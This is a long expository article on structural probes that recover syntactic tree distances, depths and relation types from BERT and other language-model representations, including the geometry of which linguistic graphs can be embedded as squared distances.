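# Which linguistic properties structural probes can recover from the geometry of language-model representations

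## What a structural probe measures

A structural probe tests whether a language model's internal numbers are arranged like a linguistic structure. The researcher takes the list of numbers that the model computes for each word of a sentence, applies the same linear map to every list, and checks whether the distances between the mapped lists match the distances between the words in a grammatical analysis of the sentence. Hewitt and Manning introduced the method in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations* (2019) and tried it on ELMo and BERT, two widely used models of the time. They could reconstruct most of an English sentence's grammatical tree this way. Other researchers have since applied the method to much larger models and to other kinds of structure, and have argued about what a good score means.

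### Words as points, sentences as trees

A language model is a neural network trained on a large body of text to predict words from the words around them. It represents each word as a word vector, a list of numbers that can be treated as the coordinates of a point. Older methods such as word2vec gave each word the same vector wherever it occurred. ELMo, BERT and their successors compute a word's vector from both the word and its sentence, so *store* gets different vectors in "the store was shut" and "we store grain". They do this in a stack of layers, each of which revises the vectors from the layer below using the other words in the sentence. BERT-base has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and BERT-large has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. Because a word has a different vector at every layer, a probing result about BERT applies only to the layer that was probed.

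These models aren't given any grammar to learn from, but *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's plain-language companion to the paper, gives a reason to suspect that they learn some anyway. The sentence *The chef who ran to the store was out of food* contains the string "the store was out of food", but the chef is the one without food. A model that has to guess the next sentence (for example, that the chef stocks up and goes back to the restaurant) will do better if its vectors somehow pair *was* with *chef*.

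A dependency tree writes such pairings down. Every word except one hangs from another word, its head, and the word left over is the root of the tree. Here is the chef sentence in the style of the Stanford Dependencies, the annotation scheme that Hewitt and Manning used:

| Word | The | chef | who | ran | to | the | store | was | out | of | food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | chef | was | ran | chef | ran | store | to | (root) | was | out | of |
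| Depth | 2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Each link also has a type, such as "subject" for the link between *was* and *chef*, but the 2019 probes did not use link types. They used two quantities, depth and tree distance. The depth of a word is the number of links between it and the root. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path that joins them. *Chef* and *was* are one link apart, and *store* and *was* are four links apart, by way of *to*, *ran* and *chef*. Tree distance can differ sharply from word distance, which is how far apart two words are in the sentence. *Store* is right next to *was*, and *chef* is six words before it.

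### From labels to geometry

Before 2019, most researchers used probes to answer a simpler kind of question. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes the usual procedure. A researcher takes sentences in which each word has a label, such as its part of speech, runs them through the model, and records the vectors at one layer. The researcher then trains a separate small classifier to predict each word's label from its vector. If the classifier does well on words that were not in its training data, the vectors presumably contain information about parts of speech. The survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) points out that the score depends on the classifier and its training data as well as on the language model. The probe family, the set of functions from which training can select, matters a great deal because a large enough network could learn the task by itself.

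A classifier of this sort takes one vector and returns one label, but a tree describes relations between words. One could train a classifier on pairs of words to predict whether the first is the head of the second, which is roughly how many parsers work and what Hewitt and Manning's reviewers suggested. Hewitt and Manning wanted to test the more specific hypothesis that the distance between each pair of words in the tree agrees with the distance between their vectors.

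They would hardly agree in the raw vectors, which also have to hold information about meaning, spelling, topic and much else. Hewitt and Manning therefore allowed one linear map, a matrix B, to stretch some directions of the space and flatten others before anyone measures a distance. Writing hᵢ and hⱼ for the vectors of the i-th and j-th words, the distance probe predicts the tree distance between them as

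‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²

which is the squared straight-line distance between the two points after the map. (They squared it because the fit was better that way, a choice that later work explained geometrically.) The matrix is the same for every word of every sentence. This is what gives the test its bite, since the probe cannot adjust itself to a sentence. An equivalent way to put it is that B defines a new way of measuring lengths and angles in the model's own space, through the matrix BᵀB, and the hypothesis is that one such measure turns the space into a map of syntax.

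Training fits B to parsed sentences. For a sentence of n words with true tree distances d(i, j), the loss is

(1/n²) Σ |d(i, j) − ‖B(hᵢ − hⱼ)‖²|

where the sum runs over all pairs of words, and training minimises the total over all sentences. In the chef sentence the pair *store* and *was* contributes the gap between the prediction and 4, and the pair *chef* and *was* the gap between the prediction and 1. Dividing by n² keeps long sentences from dominating: a sentence of 30 words has 435 pairs, one of 10 words only 45. The language model itself stays frozen throughout. Where BERT splits a rare word into pieces, Hewitt and Manning averaged the vectors of the pieces, and they note that this makes their BERT scores a lower bound.

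A separate probe, with its own matrix, predicts a word's depth as ‖Bhᵢ‖², the squared length of the mapped vector, so the root should land near the origin and deeper words farther out. Of two linked words, the deeper one is the dependent, which distance alone cannot show because it is the same in both directions.

### Turning distances back into a tree

True tree distances determine the tree, since the linked pairs are exactly those at distance one. Predicted distances are never this exact, so Hewitt and Manning turned them into a tree by computing the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total predicted distance. A standard procedure starts from any word and repeatedly adds the shortest link between a word already in the tree and one outside it, until every word is included. For a sentence of n words, the result always has n − 1 links, as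 a dependency tree does.

The main score, UUAS (undirected unlabelled attachment score), is the share of true links that the predicted tree contains, ignoring their direction and type and leaving out punctuation. The second score, the distance correlation (DSpr in the papers), uses the distances between all pairs of words, not only linked ones. For each word, it is the Spearman rank correlation between the true and predicted distances to every other word, which is 1 if the two orders agree perfectly and around 0 if they are unrelated. Hewitt and Manning averaged it over sentences of each length from 5 to 50 words and then over the lengths.

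Both scores depend only on the order of the predicted distances. A map that returned 1, 3 and 9 where the tree has 1, 2 and 3 would score perfectly on both. The probe is trained to make squared distance equal the number of links, as in the hypothesis, but a high score is evidence for the slightly weaker claim that words nearer in the tree are nearer in the mapped space.

The two scores can also disagree about which probe is better. In *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) kept the linear map and changed only the loss. Their version computes the minimum spanning tree during training and penalises the map whenever the true tree has a greater total distance than the predicted one. They compared the two losses in nine languages, using the last layer of multilingual BERT. The parser-style loss gave a higher UUAS in seven of them, by 11.1 points in English,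 while the original loss gave the higher distance correlation in all nine. The results differ because a tree over 20 words has 19 links among 190 pairs, so UUAS does not directly score nine tenths of the pairs in Hewitt and Manning's loss. A map trained on trees only has to distinguish near pairs from far ones. Hall Maudslay and colleagues tentatively concluded that UUAS is the better score and their parser the better probe. The 2019 UUAS results, which came from distance-trained probes, may therefore well understate how many links a linear map could recover.

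### The 2019 results

Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on the Penn Treebank, a collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles annotated by hand with their grammatical structure, and scored them on its standard test section. They included four baselines because a score of 80 per cent is hard to interpret without knowing what a probe would score on a representation that contains no grammar.

The simplest baseline uses no vectors. It links each word to the next, and it recovers 48.9 per cent of the links because about half of the links in English newspaper text join neighbouring words. The next baseline uses ELMo's layer 0, whose vectors reflect a word's spelling but not its context or position. The "decay" baseline gives each word an average of these vectors over the whole sentence, in which the weight of another word halves with every step of distance. The last and strongest baseline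 feeds the layer 0 vectors through a BiLSTM, a network that reads the sentence in both directions, with random, untrained weights. This BiLSTM is the same size as ELMo's and can mix information between words in the same way.

| Vectors | UUAS (%) | Distance correlation | Root found (%) | Depth correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo layer 0 (no context) | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
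| Decay average | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Random BiLSTM | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The most important comparison is between the random network and the trained ones. ELMo beats its untrained counterpart by 17.2 points of UUAS, and since the two have the same capacity, the difference must come from what ELMo learned by predicting words. Hewitt and Manning found that the random network's trees were mostly chains with simple deviations. BERT's best layer beats the same baseline by 22.7 points, but BERT, unlike the baseline, is a transformer, and the table has no untrained transformer for comparison.

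For the depth probe, "root found" is the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root, and the depth correlation compares the predicted order of depths with the true order. Even the baseline of context-free vectors finds the root in 54.3 per cent of sentences, presumably because the root of an English sentence is usually a verb and many verbs are recognisable on their own. Mixing in the vectors of neighbouring words with decaying weights does not improve that result. A word's depth therefore depends partly on what kind of word it is, so a depth score needs to be reported with a context-free baseline.

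The best layers are somewhat past the middle in both BERT models. In BERT-large, layer 15 has the highest UUAS, and layer 16 is best on every other score.

Hewitt also looked at sentences in which several plural nouns separate a singular subject from its verb, a classic difficulty for language models. In his four examples, the probe on layer 16 of BERT-large kept the subject and verb close together however many nouns intervened. Elsewhere, the trees had mistakes that no parser would make, such as an article attached to a verb. He presented these examples as a visualisation and left a proper study to others.

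Hewitt and Manning also varied the rank of the map, the number of independent dimensions it keeps. The scores in the table come from square matrices, which can use all 1,024 dimensions of an ELMo or BERT-large vector. When they trained maps that project the vectors into smaller spaces, going beyond 64 or 128 dimensions did not improve UUAS for any of the three models. A rank of 64 is about 6 per cent of the dimensions of BERT-large, and it cuts the number of trainable values in the matrix from about a million to 65,536. The finding is consistent with a syntactic subspace, a small part of the representation that encodes tree distances while the rest serves other purposes. Because of this result, most later researchers set the rank to 64 by default.

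### What the authors claimed

Hewitt and Manning describe their hypothesis as "an extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge because it requires the distance between every pair of words to be present as a global property of the space. They set out to test for this geometric arrangement, not to measure how much a model has learned about grammar in general, and they thought a deep neural probe "almost certain to achieve higher parsing accuracies" than theirs. A weaker result would have been evidence against this arrangement, but the vectors might still have held the same information in another form.

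The strictness also had a linguistic advantage. Linguists disagree about which word is the head in many constructions, such as whether *to* governs *store* or *store* governs *to*. A probe that predicts heads has to follow one analysis, but the distances between words in a sentence are roughly the same overall under either.

### Scores since then

The 2019 results have held up in replications under similar conditions. In *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) used the same corpus, annotation scheme and loss with a rank of 64, and scored the probes on the treebank's development section. BERT-base reached a UUAS of 81.5 per cent at its best point. The other models scored slightly lower, with 78.8 for DeBERTa-v3-base, 78.3 for GPT-J, 77.6 for GPT-2 and 76.2 for ModernBERT. A larger model does not necessarily score higher,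 since GPT-J has 6 billion parameters, more than fifty times as many as BERT-base.

They also probed a model trained on sentences with the words in random order, which scored 9.3 per cent. This is roughly chance, since a tree drawn at random over n words contains any given link with probability 2/n, or 10 per cent for a sentence of 20 words. The score is oddly far below the 26.8 per cent for ELMo's context-free vectors, given that a model trained on shuffled text should still distinguish one word from another, so I would not rely on the exact number.

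The broadest figures for recent models come from Chen and Chin (2026), *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*. They trained rank-64 distance probes on every layer of 13 open Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Each model's best layer reached a UUAS of 56 to 67% and a distance correlation of 0.65 to 0.76. Scores rose from the input, plateaued in the middle of the network, and fell moderately towards the output.

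These scores are lower than BERT-large's 82.5 but not comparable with it, because Chen and Chin used the English Web Treebank, which consists of web text, and the annotation of Universal Dependencies, a scheme that draws different trees. Universal Dependencies attaches a preposition to its noun, for instance, so *store* in the chef sentence is one link away from *ran* instead of two. Hall Maudslay and colleagues, who also used Universal Dependencies, warned that their own numbers could not be compared with those of 2019 for much the same reason. The 13 models also differ from BERT because they process text from left to right, so a word's vector cannot reflect anything that comes after it. GPT-2 and GPT-J have the same limitation but still score close to 78 per cent on the newspaper corpus, which suggests that the change of corpus and annotation accounts for a good part of the gap. Measuring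 how much would require probing the newer models on the Penn Treebank.

On either corpus, the probe misses from under a fifth to more than two fifths of the links. Some of those links may be absent from the vectors. Others may be there in a form that a squared distance after a linear map cannot express. Hewitt concedes in his own essay that a probe only tests whether a model encodes something "in a manner extractable by my probe". This leaves open whether a property must take the form of a distance or a length to be found at all.

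## Writing a linguistic structure as distances and lengths

Geometry alone determines whether a linguistic structure can be written as distances and lengths, so we can check this without a language model. Given a sentence and its grammatical analysis, we try to place one point per word so that the squared distance between every two points matches the distance the analysis gives for those words. If no such placement exists, no structural probe can reproduce the distances exactly on any model, because the mapped word vectors would themselves be such a placement. If one does exist, a model might use it, and a probe can test whether it does.

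### One perpendicular step per link

Every dependency tree has an exact placement. Put the root at the origin. Give each link in the tree a direction of its own, perpendicular to the directions of all the other links, and place each word one unit away from its head in the direction of the link between them. Coenen, Reif and colleagues (2019), in *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT*, used this construction to explain Hewitt and Manning's results. (Other papers usually cite the work as "Reif et al.")

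In "The cat quickly chased the mouse", the root is *chased* and there are five links, so the placement needs five coordinates:

| Word | chased–cat | cat–The | chased–quickly | chased–mouse | mouse–the | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| cat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| quickly | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| chased | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| the | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
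| mouse | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Each link in the tree is a unit step along its own axis, so by Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them. *The* and *the* differ in four columns, so their squared distance is 4, and the path between them, through *cat*, *chased* and *mouse*, has four links. *Cat* and *quickly* are next to each other in the sentence but differ in two columns and are two links apart. The root is at the origin, so a word's squared length is its squared distance from the root, which is its depth.

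This argument works for any tree, not only dependency trees. The links can have unequal lengths, since a link of length w only needs a step of length √w. The argument also covers phrase-structure trees, in which the leaves are words and the internal nodes are phrases. Placing the whole tree and then deleting the points for the phrases leaves the distances between the words unchanged. However, no two words in a phrase-structure tree are directly linked, so a minimum spanning tree over the words would not return the phrase-structure tree.

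### Why the distance is squared

Hewitt and Manning left open why squared distances fit better than plain ones, and suggested only that it might have to do with the gradients of the training loss. The example sentence shows a geometric reason. In its tree, *chased* is linked to *cat*, *quickly* and *mouse*, so each of these three words is 1 away from *chased* and 2 away from the other two. If plain distance equalled tree distance, *cat* and *quickly* would have to lie on a straight line with *chased* at the midpoint, and so would *cat* and *mouse*. *Quickly* and *mouse* would then be at the same point, although they are two links apart in the tree.

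The same thing happens at any word with three neighbours, such as a head and two dependents. So the only trees that plain distances can represent exactly are unbranched chains.

Coenen and colleagues extended the argument to every power below 2. If a word has k neighbours, each one unit away, then at least two of the neighbours have a squared distance of at most 2k/(k − 1), which approaches 2 as k grows. With the power 1.5, the neighbours would all need a squared distance of about 2.52 from one another, but at least two of any five neighbours have a squared distance of at most 2.5. Every power below 2 fails in this way for some tree, so squaring is the lowest power that works for all trees. Higher powers also work for every tree, by a theorem of Isaac Schoenberg, but Coenen and colleagues knew of no comparably simple description of the resulting shapes. Squaring also lets ordinary flat space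 hold a tree exactly, without the curved, hyperbolic space that other researchers have proposed.

The argument concerns exact distances. UUAS and the distance correlation depend only on the order of the distances, so taking the square root of every distance would change neither. A map fitted to plain distances can still recover every link. If three neighbours are each at distance 1 from *chased*, at 120 degrees to one another, they are 1.73 apart instead of 2, which is still farther than their distance from *chased*.

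### How many dimensions a sentence needs

The distances between points determine their arrangement except for shifts, rotations and reflections, so every exact placement of a tree is a copy of the one in the table. For a sentence of n words, that placement has n − 1 mutually perpendicular steps and therefore needs at least n − 1 dimensions. A probe of rank k can thus be exact only for sentences of up to k + 1 words, which is 65 words at the usual rank of 64.

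This limit rarely matters. The probe never compares words across sentences, so different sentences can reuse the same 64 dimensions, and Hewitt and Manning considered sentences longer than 50 words rare in their test data.

Long sentences can also fit approximately if random steps replace the perpendicular ones, because two random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Coenen and colleagues call the result a random branch embedding. Each step is a random vector whose squared length is 1 on average, so the squared distance between two words is correct on average. For words m links apart in d dimensions, the standard deviation of that squared distance is m√(2/d). (The paper gives √(m/2k) without defining k, but the formula used here follows from the variance of a sum of squared normal variables.) In 64 dimensions, the squared distance is 1 ± 0.18 between linked words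 and 4 ± 0.71 between words four links apart. In the 1,024 dimensions of BERT-large, the standard deviations are 0.04 and 0.18.

A random branch embedding is also easy to build, since each word's position depends only on its head's position and one new step. A language model could therefore come close to the exact geometry without computing the whole tree in advance. The steps within a sentence must differ from one another, however. If every article stood in the same direction from its noun, the last steps to *The* and *the* would cancel out, and the two articles would have a squared distance of 2 instead of 4. Any code that gives each type of relation a single fixed direction has this problem.

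### Using one map for both distance and depth

The placement in the table gives the right distances and the right depths at the same time, but Hewitt and Manning trained a separate matrix for each. For a single matrix B to be exact for both, it must map the root of every sentence to the zero vector, because the root's depth is 0 and the squared length of its mapped vector must equal that depth. If B does this and its distances are exact, then the depths are exact too, because each word's squared length is its squared distance from the root, which equals its depth.

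This condition is strong because the same map must work for all sentences. The roots *chased* in one sentence and *was* in another have different vectors, and B must map both to zero. An invertible matrix cannot do this, because it sends only the zero vector to zero. An exact map must therefore discard some dimensions, and every root's vector must lie entirely within the discarded dimensions. Subtracting a fixed vector from every word before applying the map would relax the condition only slightly, since B would still have to map all roots to the same point.

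The depth probe has to meet this condition even when it has its own matrix, but the distance probe does not, because distances stay the same wherever the tree is in the space. In practice, the depth scores only require the root to be closer to the origin than the other words are.

Depth is otherwise a much less demanding property than distance. A single dimension can represent it exactly, with each word at the square root of its depth. Depths alone also give little information about the tree. In the example, both articles have depth 2 and both nouns have depth 1, so the depths do not show which article belongs to which noun. Once the distances are known, depth adds only the identity of the root, which determines all the other depths. A good depth score is therefore weaker evidence of tree structure than a good distance score.

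### The link lengths that BERT uses

Coenen and colleagues compared the exact placement with BERT's representations. They took layer-16 vectors from BERT-large for sentences from the Penn Treebank, applied Hewitt and Manning's distance probe and projected the results onto two dimensions. For one sentence, "The field has reserves of 21 million barrels", they drew the projected vectors beside the exact placement, a random branch embedding and a set of random points. Judged by eye, the BERT picture resembled the exact placement and the random branch embedding, but a two-dimensional picture loses most of a shape that has as many dimensions as the sentence has links.

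Coenen and colleagues also measured the average squared length of each type of link. If the placement were exact, every average would be 1. The averages ranged from about 1.2, for particles of phrasal verbs and for adverbial clauses, to about 2.5, for passive auxiliaries, fixed multiword expressions and loosely attached clauses. Prepositions were often unexpectedly close to the words they relate to. They took these systematic differences to suggest that BERT's representation of syntax has a quantitative side that dependency grammar lacks.

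The probe may simply fit rare relations worse, since they contribute little to its training loss. But rarity can't be the whole explanation, because adverbial clauses and passive auxiliaries are at opposite ends of the range, yet they are about equally common in the treebank sample that Coenen and colleagues used elsewhere in the paper. Unequal links are also compatible with a tree-shaped geometry, since a tree with unequal links has an exact placement too. A path would count against that geometry if the squared distance between its ends differed from the sum of its links' squared lengths, but averages over single links cannot show this.

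In the same paper, Coenen and colleagues asked where the rest of a word's information might be if some dimensions hold the tree. They trained a second linear map on BERT-base to bring together occurrences of a word, such as *went*, that share a sense. They tested it by assigning each new occurrence to the known sense whose average representation was nearest. Without a map, this method had an F1 score (a measure that combines precision and recall) of 71.1, against 64.8 for always choosing the most frequent sense. A trained map into 128 dimensions scored 71.2, but a random map of the same size scored 69.6, so most of the information about senses is not confined to a special part of the space. In 16 dimensions, the trained map had a clearer advantage, 65.3 against 61.0.

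They then multiplied the sense map by the syntax map and found that the product's singular values, which measure how much it stretches different directions, fell to zero faster than those of either map alone. They concluded that the two maps use perpendicular parts of the space. This is weak evidence, because the product's singular values would fall faster even if both maps favoured the same directions.

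### What distances and depths leave out

Distance and depth together show which words are linked and which word in each linked pair is the head, but not what kind of link it is. The subject *cat*, the adverb *quickly* and the object *mouse* all have depth 1 and are one link from *chased*. If *cat* and *mouse* trade places, the distances and depths at each position in the sentence stay the same, so even mapped vectors that matched them perfectly would not show who chased whom.

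The model may well hold this information elsewhere. Coenen and colleagues also examined BERT-base's attention weights, which control how much each word's vector draws on every other word at each layer. Each direction between two words has its own weight, so the weights need not be symmetric. A linear classifier using only these weights decided whether two words were linked with 85.8 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50. A second classifier, given linked pairs, chose the right relation out of 30 types in 71.9 per cent of cases. It found 83 per cent of the subjects and 66 per cent of the direct objects. These results show that information about types is available in a simple form in the attention weights, rather than in distances between word vectors. One way to search the vectors themselves is to use a probe that looks for directions between linked words, not only their distance.

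The minimum spanning tree imposes a different limit because it never contains a loop. Many analyses of meaning give some words two heads, which can create loops. In "Alice wants to leave", Alice is the one who wants and also the one who would leave, so *Alice* is linked to both verbs. If *wants* is also linked to *leave*, the three words form a triangle. Squared distances can represent this triangle exactly, as three points all one unit apart, but a spanning tree has to omit one of the three links. Exact distances would still show all three links as the pairs at distance 1, so the link is lost only when the researcher turns the distances into a tree.

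### Two predicates with three shared arguments

Even squared distances cannot represent some graphs exactly. In "Alice offered and then sold Bob the car", the predicates *offered* and *sold* share the arguments *Alice*, *Bob* and *car*. A semantic graph of this sentence with only the links between predicates and arguments has five nodes and six links. Any two arguments are two links apart through either predicate, and the two predicates are two links apart through any argument. The following calculation shows that no placement of the nodes, in any number of dimensions, makes every squared distance equal the number of links between the two nodes.

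The three arguments must have squared distances of 2 from one another, so they form an equilateral triangle with sides of √2. The squared distance from the centre of this triangle to each corner is 2/3. Each predicate must be at distance 1 from all three corners, which puts it on a perpendicular through the centre, at a squared height of 1 − 2/3 = 1/3. The two predicates are farthest apart when they are on opposite sides of the triangle, where their squared distance is 4 × 1/3 = 4/3, less than the 2 that the graph requires.

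With m shared arguments, the same calculation gives a maximum squared distance of 4/m between the predicates. For two shared arguments this is 2, exactly what the graph requires, and the four words form a square with the predicates at opposite corners. For three or more, the maximum is below 2, so no placement satisfies the graph's distances.

A direct link between the two predicates removes the problem, and many annotation schemes would include one in this sentence because of the *and*. The predicates then need a squared distance of only 1, which is below the maximum of 4/3. A link between two of the arguments is not enough. In "Alice offered and then sold Bob her car", a scheme that marks ownership would link *car* to *Alice*. This shortens one side of the triangle and raises the maximum to 12/7, or about 1.71, which is still less than the required 2. Whether squared distances can represent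 the sentence therefore depends on both the sentence and the annotation scheme.

### A test for any graph

Schoenberg's work of the 1930s provides a general test for whether an exact placement exists. Each node gets a weight, positive or negative, and the weights must add up to zero. The test multiplies the two weights in each pair of nodes by the distance between the nodes, then adds up the results. If an exact placement exists, this sum equals minus the squared length of the weighted sum of the points, so it cannot be positive. Schoenberg also proved the converse, that an exact placement exists if the sum is not positive for any choice of weights. Mathematicians say such distances are of negative type.

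In the offering and selling example, each predicate gets a weight of 3 and each argument a weight of −2. The pair of predicates contributes 18, the three pairs of arguments contribute 24, and the six linked pairs contribute −36. The total is 6, which is positive, so no exact placement exists. To test any graph, one finds the weights that make the sum as large as possible, a standard calculation on the table of distances.

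Obata (2022), in *Primary Non-QE Graphs on Six Vertices*, applied this test to all connected graphs with up to six nodes. Every graph with up to four nodes has an exact placement. Only two graphs with five nodes have none, and both appear in the example: three shared arguments, and three shared arguments with one link between two of them. (Obata identifies the second graph only by a drawing and a number, but the calculation above shows that this graph fails, and there is no other candidate.) Of the 112 graphs with six nodes, 27 have no exact placement, and 24 of those contain one of the two five-node graphs. Adding more words cannot repair either pattern, because the five nodes remain one or two links apart unless they gain a new link among themselves, and a graph that contains them at those distances has no exact placement either.

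Some kinds of graph always have exact placements. Młotkowski and Obata (2026), in *Quadratic Embedding Constants of Block Graphs and Characterization of Cactus-like Graphs*, restate Schoenberg's theorem for graphs, along with the rule that joining two graphs with exact placements at a single node produces another graph with an exact placement. Every tree therefore has one, because it can be built by joining single links in this way. Obata notes that simple loops of any length also have exact placements, so a semantic graph has one if it consists of links and simple loops that meet only at single words. The triangle in "Alice wants to leave" can therefore be attached to such a graph at any single word.

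A stricter result holds for bipartite graphs, whose nodes fall into two groups with links only between the groups. A predicate–argument graph is bipartite as long as no predicate is itself an argument. Roth and Winkler proved in *Collapse of the metric hierarchy for bipartite graphs* (1986) that such a graph has an exact placement only if its nodes can be labeled with strings of 0s and 1s so that the distance between two nodes is the number of positions in which their strings differ. The rows of the table for the cat sentence are strings of this kind. The result also gives a quicker explanation of why no exact placement exists when two predicates share three arguments. The predicates' strings differ in two positions, and the string of a shared argument must differ from each of them in one. The only such strings come from taking one predicate's string and changing one of those two positions,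 which gives two strings for three arguments.

No finite list of forbidden patterns is complete. In *On quadratic embeddability of bipartite graphs and theta graphs*, Młotkowski, Skrzypczyk and Wojtylak (2024) studied graphs made of three separate paths between the same two nodes, such as the graph formed by three shared arguments. They found infinitely many that fail without containing a smaller graph that fails. Anyone who wants to probe for a semantic graph therefore has to run Schoenberg's test on the annotated sentences themselves.

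### How much an impossible graph costs

A graph without an exact placement may still have a very good approximate one. Robertson (2023), in *Negative type and bi-lipschitz embeddings into Hilbert space*, calculated the best approximation for graphs in which every node of one group is linked to every node of the other. For two predicates and three shared arguments, his formula implies that the squared distances need to be off by a factor of only 7/6. For example, unlinked pairs can stay at a squared distance of exactly 2 while linked pairs are at 7/6 instead of 1. With m shared arguments, the factor is 3/2 − 1/m, which is below 3/2 for any m.

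In this approximation, every linked pair is still closer than every unlinked pair. The distance correlation would be perfect, and a cut-off at 1.5 would recover all six links. The error is also small compared with those that probes make on ordinary trees, which do have exact placements. In BERT, for example, Coenen and colleagues found that the average length of a link varied by a factor of about two between types of relation. The impossibility of an exact placement therefore does little to explain a low distance correlation on a predicate–argument graph of this kind. Using a spanning tree loses far more, because it returns only four links for five nodes and so misses at least two of the six, even when every distance is in the right order.

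## Recovering the direction and type of a relation

The distance between two word vectors does not show whether a noun is the subject or the object of a verb, but the direction from one vector to the other might. If subjects lay in roughly one direction from their verbs and objects in another, a researcher could identify the type of a relation from that direction. Reversing the subtraction reverses the direction, so the direction could also show which of the two words is the head.

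### Links that point the same way across languages

Chi, Hewitt and Manning (2020), in *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT*, found signs of such directions with a probe they had not trained to find them. Multilingual BERT is a single model trained on text in 104 languages. They trained the ordinary distance probe on Universal Dependencies trees in 11 of those languages. The average UUAS was 76.8 per cent, against 52.9 for a copy of the model with random weights in its attention layers. A probe trained on ten of the languages and tested on the eleventh still averaged 70.4, so the languages share much of the geometry that encodes tree distance.

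For each link, Chi and colleagues applied a map of rank 32 to the vectors of the head and the dependent, then subtracted the dependent's mapped vector from the head's. Training had pushed these differences towards a length of 1, but it used no relation types, so it did not explicitly push differences of the same type to point the same way. They plotted 100,000 of the differences in two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar vectors near one another, and coloured them by type. The points formed clusters that largely matched the types of Universal Dependencies, and links of the same type from different languages fell into the same cluster.

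Some clusters did not match the Universal Dependencies annotation scheme. Adjectives before the noun and adjectives after it formed separate clusters, although the scheme gives both the same type. Definite articles, indefinite articles, possessives and demonstratives also formed separate clusters, while indirect objects clustered with direct objects. Adjuncts generally clustered with subjects if they came near the beginning of the sentence and with objects otherwise. Word order therefore affects the direction of a link, but it matters much less for distance. Probes trained on languages that put almost all adjectives before the noun were tested on French, where they recovered 84 per cent of the links to adjectives before the noun and 86 per cent of the links to adjectives after it.

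With the randomly weighted model, most clusters contained a single word, such as one for English *for* and another for French *pour*, so the cross-lingual grouping depends on what the model learned. The major groups remained when Chi and colleagues replaced the distance probe with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions in which the vectors vary most, so the probe is not needed to find them.

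Part of the grouping may come from word classes alone, because subtracting an article's vector from a noun's will tend to give a different result from subtracting a noun's vector from a verb's, whatever the sentence. Subjects and objects are a better test because both are usually nouns attached to verbs, and they formed separate clusters. But the evidence is only visual. t-SNE plots are hard to interpret, a two-dimensional PCA plot of the same differences showed no clear pattern, and Chi and colleagues did not measure how well the clusters agree with the annotation.

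### Labelled trees from a distance probe and a classifier

*Probing for Labeled Dependency Trees* (Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank, 2022) introduced DepProbe, a simpler method for producing complete trees with directions and types. Every word except the root has exactly one head, so the type of a link can be treated as a label on the dependent. In "The cat quickly chased the mouse", *cat* is labelled "subject", *mouse* "object" and *chased* "root". DepProbe combines a distance probe with a linear classifier that gives each word a probability for each of the 37 relations in Universal Dependencies.

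To build a tree, DepProbe starts from the word with the highest probability of being the root. It then grows the minimum spanning tree outwards from that word, giving each new word its most probable label and pointing all links away from the root. A wrong root reverses only the links on the path between it and the true root. If DepProbe chose *cat* as the root of the example but found all the right links, only the link between *cat* and *chased* would have the wrong direction.

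Müller-Eberstein and colleagues tested DepProbe on Multilingual BERT in 13 languages. On average, it found the right head for 67 per cent of words. Its labelled attachment score (LAS), which counts only words with both the right head and the right type, was 60 per cent. A full parser that also retrained the language model scored 91 and 88 per cent on these two measures, but it adjusted 183 million values, compared with DepProbe's 127,000. Most of DepProbe's errors were wrong heads, since about nine in ten words with the right head also had the right type.

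The classifier takes one vector at a time, and it can label *the* as a determiner without any information about the rest of the sentence. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that it did well on articles, prepositions and other relations whose dependents come from a small set of words. It also identified subjects and, less reliably, objects, which requires context. These results show that a linear map can recover relation types from the vectors of single words, but not that two linked words stand in a particular direction from each other.

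### How the Polar Probe works

Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2024) tested for such directions explicitly in *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models*. Their Polar Probe is a structural probe whose single linear map has to give linked words the right distance and direction, much as polar coordinates give a point's distance and bearing.

The probe works with link vectors, each of which is the head's word vector minus the dependent's. Training compares the mapped link vectors in pairs by their cosine, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they point in opposite ways. For two link vectors s and s′, the loss is

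(cos(Bs, Bs′) − t)²

where t is 1 if the links have the same type and 0 if they do not. The loss is therefore smallest when all subject links are parallel to one another and perpendicular to all object links, all determiner links and so on. These comparisons include links from different sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues multiplied the average of this loss by 10 and added it to Hewitt and Manning's distance loss, then trained one matrix to minimise the sum.

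After training, they averaged the mapped link vectors of each type to get a prototype, a typical direction for that type. Analysing a new sentence then takes three steps:

1. The minimum spanning tree over the predicted distances determines which words are linked.
2. For each linked pair, the probe subtracts one mapped vector from the other and chooses the type whose prototype has the largest cosine with the result, ignoring the sign.
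3. The sign of that cosine identifies the head. If it is positive, the head is the word whose vector came first in the subtraction, and if it is negative, the head is the other word.

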